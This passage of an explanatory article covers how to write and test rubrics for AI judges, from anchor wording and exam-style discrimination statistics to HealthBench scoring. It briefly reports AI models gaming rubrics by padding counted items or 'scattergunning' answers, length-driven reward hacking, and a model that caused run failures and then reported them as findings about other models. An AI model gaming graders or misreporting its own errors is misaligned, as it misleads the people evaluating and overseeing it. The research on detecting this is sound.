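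The anchor for 9 required original technical work with something a reader could reproduce, such as code or a dataset. The anchor for 8 required only a substantive insight with a concrete name, number, file or link. Almost any competent post without code fitted that description, so the 8s included both posts that Easton thought excellent and posts that merely reported a project's progress.

Easton tried a smaller model, and the posts still bunched at 8. A new rubric fixed this by requiring a post at level 8 both to name the specific idea it introduced and to give at least one concrete reference, such as a link or a figure. A post that did only one of these got a 7. The rubric also capped some kinds of post at 7, including news roundups and status reports. Several posts then dropped to 7 or 6, and others stayed at 8.

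This evidence is weak because Easton designed the new rubric around the same posts used to check it and was the only person to say which scores were right. Easton also lowered the threshold for an upvote from 9 to 8, which would have produced 17 upvotes under the old rubric too. Still, it is sensible to look at the answers that share a level, decide which are better, and find a visible feature that the better ones have and the others lack. The next step is to measure whether the new criterion separates good answers from better ones.

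### Is the fault in the rubric, the judge or the answers?

When judges disagree about who has reached the top level, making the anchor clearer helps only if the anchor is the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, have a simple way to check whether it is. They study emotional-support conversations, in which a judge scores qualities such as warmth and the restraint not to give advice, each from 1 to 10.

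Running the same judge twice is of little use here, because a judge can apply its own reading of a vague anchor very consistently. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about fifteen times as much between different judges as between repeat runs of one judge.

One test is to rewrite the criteria so that a judge can count something instead of forming an impression, then have strong and weak judges score the same answers under both versions. For instance, "holds back from giving advice" might become "makes no suggestion before the user asks for one". When Huang and colleagues ran this test, the rewrite cut the spread of scores among strong judges by 85%, and those judges agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. The scores of a weak judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, hardly changed.

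If the rewrite removes the disagreement, the rubric caused it. If disagreement remains only with the weak judge, that judge is the cause, and the developer needs a better model because more editing will not help. If strong judges agree under the countable version but still give nearly every answer the same level, the answers are alike in what the judges are counting. The developer then needs to add a harder level to the scale or use harder prompts.

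Twenty cases is a small sample, and judges can agree without measuring what matters. For example, they can all count the suggestions in an answer correctly, but that number is a poor guide to whether the person felt heard. A rewrite passes the test most easily when it replaces a hard question with an easy one, so someone has to check that the better answers still get the highest scores.

An empty top level calls for a different check, because the anchor might be unreachable. One can tell the model in plain words what the anchor requires and see whether its score moves. In the same study, restraint with advice was the lowest-scoring quality across the leading models. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 its score fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above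 GPT-4.1's usual level. So GPT-5 could reach the higher levels, and it had scored low because of how it behaves by default. If the instruction doesn't move the score, the next thing to try is an answer from an expert.

Human ratings can also hit a ceiling, and they then can't be used to validate a new anchor because they no longer separate the answers. Huang and colleagues compared their rubric with the self-ratings of people who had given emotional support. The rank correlation was 0.40 by a formula that assumes no ties, but only 0.15 by a measure designed for ties, because so many of the self-ratings were at the top of the five-point scale.

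Agreement about the very best answers is limited evidence that a rubric works, because scores converge to some extent near the ends of any fixed scale. If a group of judges averages 9.8 out of 10, none of them can be far from the others. Judges in the study disagreed most about middling answers and less about those near the ends of the scale. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric works, since middling quality is the most debatable.

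### What counting invites

A model can meet a countable anchor by adding more of what is counted without improving the answer. If level 5 requires three risks, a model can list one real risk and two trivial ones. Easton's rubric rewards posts that name a new idea, and an agent can coin a name for any idea. Vague anchors also invite padding, but a countable anchor specifies exactly what to pad with, and a model rewarded for the count has many opportunities to learn this.

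By its own account, Mercor (2026), a company that builds tests of professional work for AI agents, ran into a version of this. Some agents "scattergunned", offering many candidate answers so that one might match the rubric. Mercor changed its judge so that an item satisfied in this way scores zero while the rest of the answer keeps its marks. To do this, its researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 agent runs by hand, then used an automatic method to improve the judge's prompt.

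Part of the solution is to specify in the anchor which items count. "Names three risks" allows any risk to count, so a better anchor is "names the risks that led patients to stop treatment", which can be tied to the trial report. A summary can still bury those risks among ten others, so the anchor or a separate criterion should also specify how to score an answer with irrelevant additions.

### Borrowing a standard from outside

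An anchor writer can also base the top level on work that people already accept. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the graders use the rubric they would apply to an employee, and that 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

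Such a top level is reachable, because employees reach it every week. It also left the models plenty of room to improve. The leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round, which covered 11 tasks and six models according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues count that result as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

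Epoch later tested six newer models in the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Such an index ranks models against one another, so its leaders may still fall short of what an employer needs. The two measures can also order models differently. In October the index put GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, but the two tied at 65% on the office tasks. There are so few of these tasks that one or two can shift the average noticeably.

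According to Hong and colleagues, evaluating tasks by this standard takes more work than most benchmarks do. The standard also doesn't measure how much better than an employee's the work is. When Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, Epoch removed that task from the set and began to automate part of the work. This leaves room for higher scores, but averages from before and after the change are not comparable. The full score was still informative for Epoch, which wanted to know whether the work was good enough to use.

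The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and count it as a success if it is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. Almost no AI work reached the top level at first, but the level was known to be reachable because a professional had already done every project.

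The evaluators also have the professional's work in front of them. A judge given only the anchor "as good as a professional would write" has no such example and must supply its own standard, much as with "native-like".

### Four drafts for the trial summary

The manager now has to write the description of level 5 for the criterion "Reports the serious side effects". Level 4 is for a summary that gives the rate of serious bleeding on the drug but not on placebo. Suppose the rates in the trial were 3% on the drug and 1% on placebo, and the judge has the trial report. For each draft below, there is a summary that the judge would score wrongly if it followed the draft.

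| Draft of level 5 | Answer that breaks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "An outstanding account of the risks, worthy of a leading heart specialist" | "Serious bleeding: 3% on the drug, 1% on placebo." | The judge gives a 4, since a specialist could always say more |
| "Reports serious bleeding and gives a figure" | "Serious bleeding occurred in 3% of patients on the drug." | The answer gets a 5, though the board can't tell how much of the bleeding the drug caused |
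| "Gives at least five side-effect rates" | The rates of headache, nausea, cough, rash and dizziness | The answer gets a 5 without mentioning the bleeding |
| "Gives the rates of serious bleeding on the drug and on placebo, and weighs the extra bleeds against the readmissions avoided" | "For every 100 patients treated for a year, the drug prevents 4 readmissions and causes 2 serious bleeds (3% against 1%)." | The answer gets a 5, though the trial excluded patients over 75 and most of the hospital's patients are older |

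This rubric uses the "leading heart specialist" as its top standard, as other rubrics use the native speaker. A specialist given ten pages would certainly write more, but the manager asked for one page. If the manager keeps this draft, level 5 will probably go unused, and judges will interpret the specialist standard differently.

The second draft has the opposite fault and is too easy to meet. The sample answer for level 4 also fits its description of level 5, so the judge can justify either score. Most summaries that mention the bleeding at all will include the 3%, so many will score 5.

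Judges using the third draft would agree almost perfectly, because they only have to count to five, so it would do well on a test that measured only agreement. It is also the easiest draft for a model to exploit, since trial reports list dozens of minor side effects and a model can copy five of them in one line.

The fourth draft is the best. A summary can meet it in one sentence, so it is reachable within a page. The judge can check both rates against the report and then check the arithmetic (20 − 16 = 4 readmissions avoided and 3 − 1 = 2 extra bleeds per 100 patients). To find out whether the draft leaves room above the typical summary, the manager can score twenty recent ones. If eighteen get a 5, the draft is too easy for these models.

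It also leaves a gap between levels 4 and 5. A summary that gives both bleeding rates but doesn't weigh them against the readmissions is too good for level 4 as written and not good enough for level 5. Unless the manager widens level 4 to include such summaries, the judge will decide case by case which score to give them.

The trial's exclusion of patients over 75 is harder to deal with. A summary that warned the board about it would be more useful than the one in the table, but both would get a 5. The manager could add "and names any group the trial left out", but every addition gives the judge one more thing to get wrong and makes a 5 slightly harder to reach. The age limit also affects the readmission figures as much as the bleeding, so it probably deserves its own criterion, such as "Says whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital's".

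## Criteria that separate good answers from better ones

The manager can't tell from the wording alone whether "Says whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital's" will help rank summaries. If no summary mentions the age limit, they all fail the criterion, and if the request asks about age, they will probably all pass. The criterion helps only when some summaries meet it, others don't, and the ones that do tend to be better. Exam designers call this property discrimination, and it can vary from one set of answers to another.

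### Three statistics from exam design

Classical test theory, the statistics behind many school exams, has three simple measures of how well a criterion discriminates between answers. The first is the variance of the criterion's verdicts, which is p(1 − p) if a share p of the answers meets it. The second is the discrimination index, which is the pass rate in the top half of the answers minus the pass rate in the bottom half. The third is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between the verdict (1 or 0) and the answer's total score.

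Suppose a pharmacist ranks ten trial summaries by how well they explain the drug's benefits and risks, and a judge checks each summary against four criteria. The best summary counts as 10 points in the correlation and the worst as 1.

| Criterion | Summaries that meet it | Variance | Index | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the main result | All ten | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Gives the bleeding rates on drug and placebo | The top five | 0.25 | 1 | 0.87 |
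| Keeps to one page | Two of the top five, four of the bottom five | 0.24 | −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Says whether the patients resemble the hospital's | Only the best | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

The bleeding criterion can be more useful than the page limit even though their variances are almost equal. A criterion that k of ten summaries meet splits k(10 − k) of the 45 possible pairs, so the bleeding criterion, which five summaries meet, splits 25 pairs, and the page limit, which six meet, splits 24. The bleeding criterion puts all 25 of its pairs in the pharmacist's order. If the one-page summaries are those ranked 2nd, 4th, 6th, 7th, 9th and 10th, the page limit puts 17 of its 24 pairs in the wrong order, because the better summaries tend to be longer than a page.

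A different weakness of the index is that it can't exceed 0.2 when only one summary in ten meets the criterion. An editor who kept only criteria with an index above 0.3 would delete the criterion in the last row, even though it picks out the best summary, as a top anchor should. Its correlation of 0.52 reflects its usefulness better.

All these numbers depend on the set of summaries being scored. If the hospital switches to a model whose summaries are all as good as the top five, every summary meets the bleeding criterion, and the index falls from 1 to 0 even though the criterion's wording is the same.

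### Matching criteria to the systems

Some automatic pipelines drop only the criteria with zero variance. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, object that such a filter can't rank the criteria it keeps. They use item response theory, a later branch of exam statistics, which gives each system an ability θ and each criterion a difficulty b and a steepness a. The chance that a system meets the criterion is

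P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information the criterion gives about systems of that ability is a²P(1 − P). This is the variance again, worked out for one level of ability and multiplied by the steepness squared. Take a criterion with a = 2 and b = 0, on a scale where the average system has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The average system meets it half the time, and the information is 1. A system two standard deviations above the average meets it 98% of the time, and the information is only 0.07.

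Choosing the most informative criteria can save a lot of grading. Chen and colleagues tested 15 systems that write financial research. On decision-support tasks, they needed 49 criteria chosen this way to come close to a reference ranking, compared with 131 chosen at random. But a simpler model, which assumes that all criteria discriminate equally sharply between systems, fitted the data better in five of their six collections once they penalised extra parameters. The savings therefore seem to come mostly from matching the difficulty of the criteria to the systems. Fifteen systems are too few to show reliably which criteria discriminate most sharply.

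### Prosa's five filters

The Brazilian benchmark *Prosa* started with 12,920 yes/no criteria for 1,000 conversations and filtered the criteria using the answers of 16 models. For the first three filters, at least two of three judges had to agree on the verdicts.

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Criteria that all 16 models meet |
| Impossible | Criteria that all 16 models fail |
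| Misaligned | Criteria that the two top-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring model meets |
| Unstable | Criteria whose verdict changes when one judge grades the same model three times |
| Empty question | Questions with no criteria left |

The filters removed 4,512 criteria, about 35%, and 19 questions. After filtering, all 16 models had the same rank under the two judges that differed most, up from 14 before. The average gap between neighbouring models grew from 2.22 to 3.26 points. The share of verdicts on which all three judges agreed fell from 87.6% to 83.8%, mainly because the filters removed the easy cases. The published figures imply that the judges had agreed on about 95% of the verdicts for the removed criteria.

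The wider gaps are weaker evidence than they look. A model's score is the percentage of the remaining criteria that it meets, so removing criteria on which all models tie widens every gap. If one model meets 80 of 100 criteria and another meets 78, they are 2 points apart. If 20 criteria that both meet are removed, the models meet 60 and 58 of the remaining 80 and are 2.5 points apart. If all models had tied on every criterion that *Prosa* removed, the average gap would have grown by a factor of 12,920 / 8,408, to 3.41, which is slightly more than it actually grew.

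The perfect agreement on ranks is better evidence, but the judges disagreed on only two ranks before filtering, and *Prosa* checked the result on the same 16 models and three judges that had shaped the filters. Most of the improvement came from the earlier switch to yes/no criteria. When the judges gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10, they agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks.

The misaligned filter is also crude because it uses only three models. A criterion unrelated to quality that each model meets half the time has a one-in-eight chance of triggering it. In the pharmacist's ranking, the filter would keep the page limit, despite its index of −0.4, because the second-best summary meets the limit.

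The impossible filter deletes any criterion that all 16 models fail. Such a criterion may be badly written, or it may describe an answer that no model can write yet. *Prosa* released the filtered criteria as a fixed set, so a future model that meets a deleted criterion will get no credit for it.

### Splitting broad criteria

Filtering can't add a distinction that the original criteria missed. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method from Meta that breaks broad criteria into finer ones. A language model proposes criteria based on the prompt and eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model must split it. For example, "reports the side effects" might become "gives the bleeding rate on placebo" and "says how serious the bleeds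 were".

One filter then discards any new criterion that favours an answer from the small model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, and another discards near-duplicates. The process stops after a set number of rejected proposals (15 in the main experiments). The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

RRD splits a criterion that four of eight answers meet, even though such a criterion has the highest possible variance. This pushes the rubric towards criteria that few answers meet.

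Shen and colleagues also work out when extra criteria should help. If m criteria each point slightly in the right direction and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide as much evidence as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the evidence when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 0.3 it only raises the equivalent number of independent criteria from 2.5 to 3.0. The best version of RRD therefore adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria do not count twice.

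The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers with each kind of rubric. The JudgeBench test uses 350 difficult pairs, and the second collection has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human chat preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
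| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from showing the rubric writer some answers. The further gain, from 66.8% to 70.0%, could be chance because there were only 350 pairs. The larger collection gives firmer support for splitting, because ordinary rubrics did worse there than no rubric, while RRD did better than no rubric.

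RRD's results depended heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. Its best version scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 60.3% when Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that strong samples reveal which criteria are too coarse, since several good answers meet them at once.

An independent comparison was less favourable. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the equal-weights version of RRD with newer models on nine sets of answer pairs. RRD averaged 71.55%, against 71.07% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. On individual sets, RRD gained 10.7 points on reasoning and 6.7 on one of the mathematics sets, but lost 9.7 on safety. Shen and colleagues had warned that their first filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, because it assumes that the stronger model gives the better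 answer. That may explain the loss on safety, though Yang and colleagues did not test it.

### Adding harder criteria

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds harder criteria instead of splitting the existing ones. Its rubrics cover about 110,000 prompts and were built in three stages. First, a model writes criteria, given a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. Next, a model merges drafts from several different models into one rubric. Finally, in a stage the paper calls difficulty evolution, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, a rubric that already has a criterion for correct code might gain one for handling an edge case efficiently.

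To test the stages, Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics from each step of the process.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus sample answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Plus merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Plus harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The harder criteria brought the largest single gain on LLMEval-Med, a second medical test, but only 1.2 points on HealthBench, where the first step helped more. Each row adds a stage to the one above it, so the table can't show the effect of the harder criteria alone.

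Li and colleagues also report that the large model Qwen3-235B averages only about 0.6 on their rubrics, which leaves room for improvement. But a low average doesn't show that the rubrics distinguish between models, because every model could score 0.6, and unnecessary criteria lower scores just as difficult ones do. The clearly different score distributions of smaller and larger models are better evidence.

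### Length in disguise

A criterion can separate answers well only because longer answers are more likely to meet it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. These are correlations, and the paper doesn't claim that the criteria caused the growth.

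Suppose four of the top five summaries are long, but only one of the bottom five is. If all the long summaries mention nausea and none of the short ones do, the criterion "mentions nausea" has an index of 4/5 − 1/5, or 0.6. Calculated separately for long and short summaries, the index is 0, because the criterion doesn't distinguish between summaries of similar length.

A criterion can favour longer answers and still be valid, though. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 science answers by inserting known correct claims, so the right verdict on every criterion was certain. The number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the correct score, partly because answers with more of the right claims were longer. Removing every criterion that favours long answers would have removed some valid ones.

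### Criteria that wear out

In training, the set of answers changes as the model improves. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, tracked when all eight scripts in a group first got full credit on each of the original criteria. More and more criteria reached that point, at a faster rate later in training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that in nearly all the groups where every answer got the same reward, and the model therefore learned nothing, every answer had met all the criteria.

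Updating the rubric seems to help. *RARE* compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in the same order, one with the old rubric and one with the first revision. The revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types of video on a fixed set of measures. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one revision for each type.

A criterion's wording still gives some clues to how it will behave. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) trained a model to predict each criterion's difficulty and steepness from its text. Rewards based on these predictions led to scores 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than rewards based on observed pass rates with equal steepness. Updating the predictor during training added another 0.5 points, which suggests that predictions made at the start become outdated.

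### The prime number in two steps

Yang and colleagues describe a criterion that separates answers but isn't needed. The question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the rubric requires the answer 29. A proposed second criterion would require the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps.

A simple way to test a new criterion is to write an answer that meets it, edit the answer so that it no longer does, and see which version is better. For example, the first version might factor 21 and 27 and show that 29 is prime, while the edited version says only "Answer: (C)". The first version is clearly better because it explains the answer. Since the edit removed that explanation, the comparison doesn't show that the criterion itself is useful.

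*Rubrics on Trial* therefore adds a test in the other direction. A model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, such as a single sentence that picks 29 because 3 divides both of the other numbers, and then edits this answer to use two steps. The two versions are equally good, so the criterion is unnecessary. The method accepts a new criterion only if the version that meets it wins both tests.

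Rubrics built this way picked the better answer 79.24% of the time on the nine sets, compared with 76.11% without the second test. In training, their advantage over other rubric methods depended on the model. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, with scores corrected for length, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.5 with these rubrics and 35.7 with the next best method. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the scores were 43.95 and 43.86.

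Such tests are necessary because reading the criteria can miss a harmful one. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, then asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

### Judging criteria by their own total

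The pharmacist's ranking came from outside the rubric. Most automatic methods have no outside ranking, so they compare the score on each criterion with the total score, which is calculated from the same criteria.

Part of the problem is that a criterion correlates with any total that includes it. If a rubric has K uncorrelated criteria with equal variance and weight, each one correlates with the total at 1/√K, or about 0.32 for ten criteria. Exam designers easily correct for this by leaving the criterion out of the total before they calculate the correlation.

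The correction doesn't help when most of the other criteria are wrong in the same way. *Rubrics on Trial* gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. One response is correct but fails two style criteria, while another is incorrect but meets both. With equal weights, the correct response scores 1/3 and the incorrect one 2/3. Judged by that total, the style criteria discriminate perfectly and the correctness criterion favors the wrong response. A filter based on the total would therefore delete the correctness criterion.

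Agreement among criteria can come from the judge's mistakes. Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently yes/no criteria rank answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of verdicts wrong, yet its KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for perfect verdicts. If its errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they were clustered, which made the criteria look more consistent. The spread in answer quality affects KR-20 more. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 for answers of similar quality to 0.68 for answers of very different quality.

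One partial remedy, used by Chen and colleagues, is to choose criteria with one half of the rubric and test them against a ranking from the other half. This keeps a criterion from contributing to the ranking it is tested against, but both halves still come from the same rubric writers and judges. *EvoRubric* (2026) has a similar limitation because it rewards groups of criteria for agreeing with other groups. It also uses a frozen copy of the original model to check whether each criterion is valid, since a criterion that separates answers may test for something the task does not require.

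*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has five simulated experts list a task's objectives and rate how well each criterion serves each one. The method mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality, to check that the experts rate real criteria higher. It does not use the total score, but the experts are language models and may share the judge's preferences.

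A rubric can also be tested on answers whose order is already known. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that detailed human criteria written for one question were better than more general ones at ranking a human-written answer above an answer generated from randomly chosen rubrics. Those answers are easy to tell apart, so a rubric could pass this test without being able to rank two good answers.

For the trial summaries, the pharmacist's ranking is the best check available, but it reflects only what the pharmacist looked at. An editor who dropped every criterion with a negative index would remove the page limit, which has an index of −0.4 on that ranking. But the manager asked for one page, so a two-page summary doesn't meet the request, even if it explains the bleeding well.

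## Criteria that check whether requirements are met

The one-page limit is a fit criterion, a checklist item for judging whether an answer meets a stated requirement. A fit criterion need not help to rank the answers, though some do, such as the one on bleeding rates in the pharmacist's ranking.

Fit criteria come in three types, which need different kinds of checking.

| Type | Example | What the judge must do | Does a blank sheet pass? |
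|---|---|---|---|
| Presence check | "Names serious bleeding as the main harm" | Find one passage | No |
| Absence check | "Makes no false claim about the trial" | Compare every claim with the trial report | Yes |
| Hard constraint | "Keeps to one page" | Measure something, which a program can often do instead | Yes |

Most rubrics need a mixture of checks. A blank response would get full marks on a rubric with only absence checks and hard constraints like these, while a false or useless addition would never lose marks on one with only presence checks.

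Judges seem to agree more on presence checks than on open-ended absence checks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked research plans written by language models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.57 to 0.63 between pairs of judges on whether a plan covered everything a rubric item asked for, and 0.20 to 0.34 on whether that part of the plan had an overlooked flaw. The vagueness of "flaw" probably explains some of the difference. An absence check that names the fault, such as "Does not say that the drug reduced deaths", is easier to apply but catches only that fault.

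### Requirements that every answer meets

*Prosa* deleted every criterion that all 16 of its models met. That makes sense for a ranking, but it can remove a safety requirement. Suppose the trial report describes individual patients, the rubric includes "Contains nothing that could identify a patient", and all ten summaries pass. If the manager drops the criterion and the hospital later switches to a model that copies a patient's initials and birth date into its summary, the score will not change.

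In GRPO training, a criterion that checks whether a requirement is met has no effect while every answer in the group passes, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to single steps of a mathematical solution, so steps that are equally good in every answer get almost no training signal.

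The criterion affects the advantages as soon as one answer fails it. If eight summaries are otherwise equal and one identifies a patient, that summary gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4. The criterion's weight doesn't change these values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In a real group, the summaries also differ in other ways, which makes the penalty smaller.

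A low kappa is not a good reason to delete such a criterion either. In the study of research plans, pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time or more on whether a plan raised ethical issues. Kappa was only about 0.2, because nearly every plan passed and the judges would often have agreed by chance. For this reason, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, reports a different statistic, Gwet's AC1.

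Keeping these criteria in a benchmark narrows the gaps between systems, but the manager can avoid this by reporting the number of violations separately from the score.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, scores replies by checking whether they meet requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Doctors wrote its 48,562 criteria, about ten for each of its 5,000 conversations.

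*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each HealthBench criterion has a text and a number of points, which can be negative. The judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive points available. A reply that meets a criterion with negative points has done something harmful, such as recommending aspirin for a baby with a fever.

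*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade the AI-written overviews in Google's search results. About 70% described content that a reply should include, and 30% described content that it should avoid. Physicians wrote 85% of the criteria, each for a single conversation. The rest came from a set of 34 consensus criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations.

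The usual measure of agreement on HealthBench is macro-F1. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and R is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Macro-F1 is the average of this number and the same number for "not met". If physicians mark 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time. Its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 for "not met" is zero.

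GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 items and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* showed that an open model can do about as well. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, got a less favourable result in a smaller check. On 52 of the original cases, its judges reached 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.728.

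These checks on the original benchmark leave two problems. The first is that the large set of physician verdicts covers only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas most of the criteria that determine a score apply to only one conversation. *MeditronFO* found that its judge was lenient on one type and strict on the other, so agreement on consensus criteria may not extend to conversation-specific ones. The second is that matching the agreement among physicians is a modest standard. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded the same answers to 78 cases, and their scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise when comparing models, but the score of a single reply remains uncertain.

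Newer judges can also be stricter than physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge aligned with physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 gave fewer "met" verdicts than the aligned judge did for all 11 models in the comparison.

Frontier models still fall well short of full marks on the harder versions of HealthBench. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1 out of 100 in June 2026, according to LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' work, it scored 60.5 in July. Both scores are adjusted for length. According to the site, the 60.5 is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards. These results predate the GPT-6 models, whose HealthBench results OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

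### When an answer meets half a requirement

HealthBench allows only "met" and "not met", but many answers partly meet a requirement. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a third verdict, "partially satisfied". The benchmark pairs 101 requests for research agents, which search the web and write long reports, with 2,593 criteria written by people. Nine annotators and three judges graded 303 reports from three commercial agents.

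Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the judges and the annotators on three levels and found a macro-F1 of 0.53 to 0.57. When they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", macro-F1 rose by almost 20 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76.

Part of this gain arises because random guessing scores higher with two levels than with three. If the levels are equally common, guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. When scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the average agreement is 0.46 with two levels and 0.32 with three, so a smaller advantage remains. The two-level results also come from merging two of the original levels, as the judges never graded these reports with a yes/no question. Merging erases every disagreement between those levels, so the result does not show how well the judges would have done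 if "partially satisfied" had never been an option.

Still, giving up partial credit did little harm in this case. The three agents' scores fell by 6 to 8 points, but their order stayed the same. Three agents are too few to show that this holds in general.

Wording mattered as much as the number of levels. Adding short examples to the criteria raised yes/no agreement by 1 to 3 points, but having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points.

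A rubric can also define partial fulfilment for each item. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an AI agent acts on. Each item has a question and three behavioural anchors, for 0, 1 and 2 points, and the 1-point anchor describes partial fulfilment. Psychologists proofread the items and rewrote unsound ones.

This design gives half credit for partly met items, whichever judge applies it. If the weights are equal, an agent that partly meets every item scores the same as one that fully meets half of them and ignores the rest. That seems reasonable for measuring how strongly an agent leans towards a value. It would be a problem for a hospital, because a summary that half covers everything the board needs may be less useful than one that fully covers the main result and the bleeding.

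### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

A judge's reading of "met" can be far from an expert's, as the study of research plans shows. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare a language model's plans from before and after training. The experts also checked each plan against ten requirements that a model had extracted from a published paper. They generally counted a requirement as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

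The three judges agreed with most experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said that a plan violated a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said that the plan met it.

The judges' instructions explain at least part of this. A judge had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven guidelines, including that it should be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. Items that seem to check only whether something is present therefore become demanding tests of quality. If a plan meets each guideline 85% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all seven only 32% of the time (0.85⁷).

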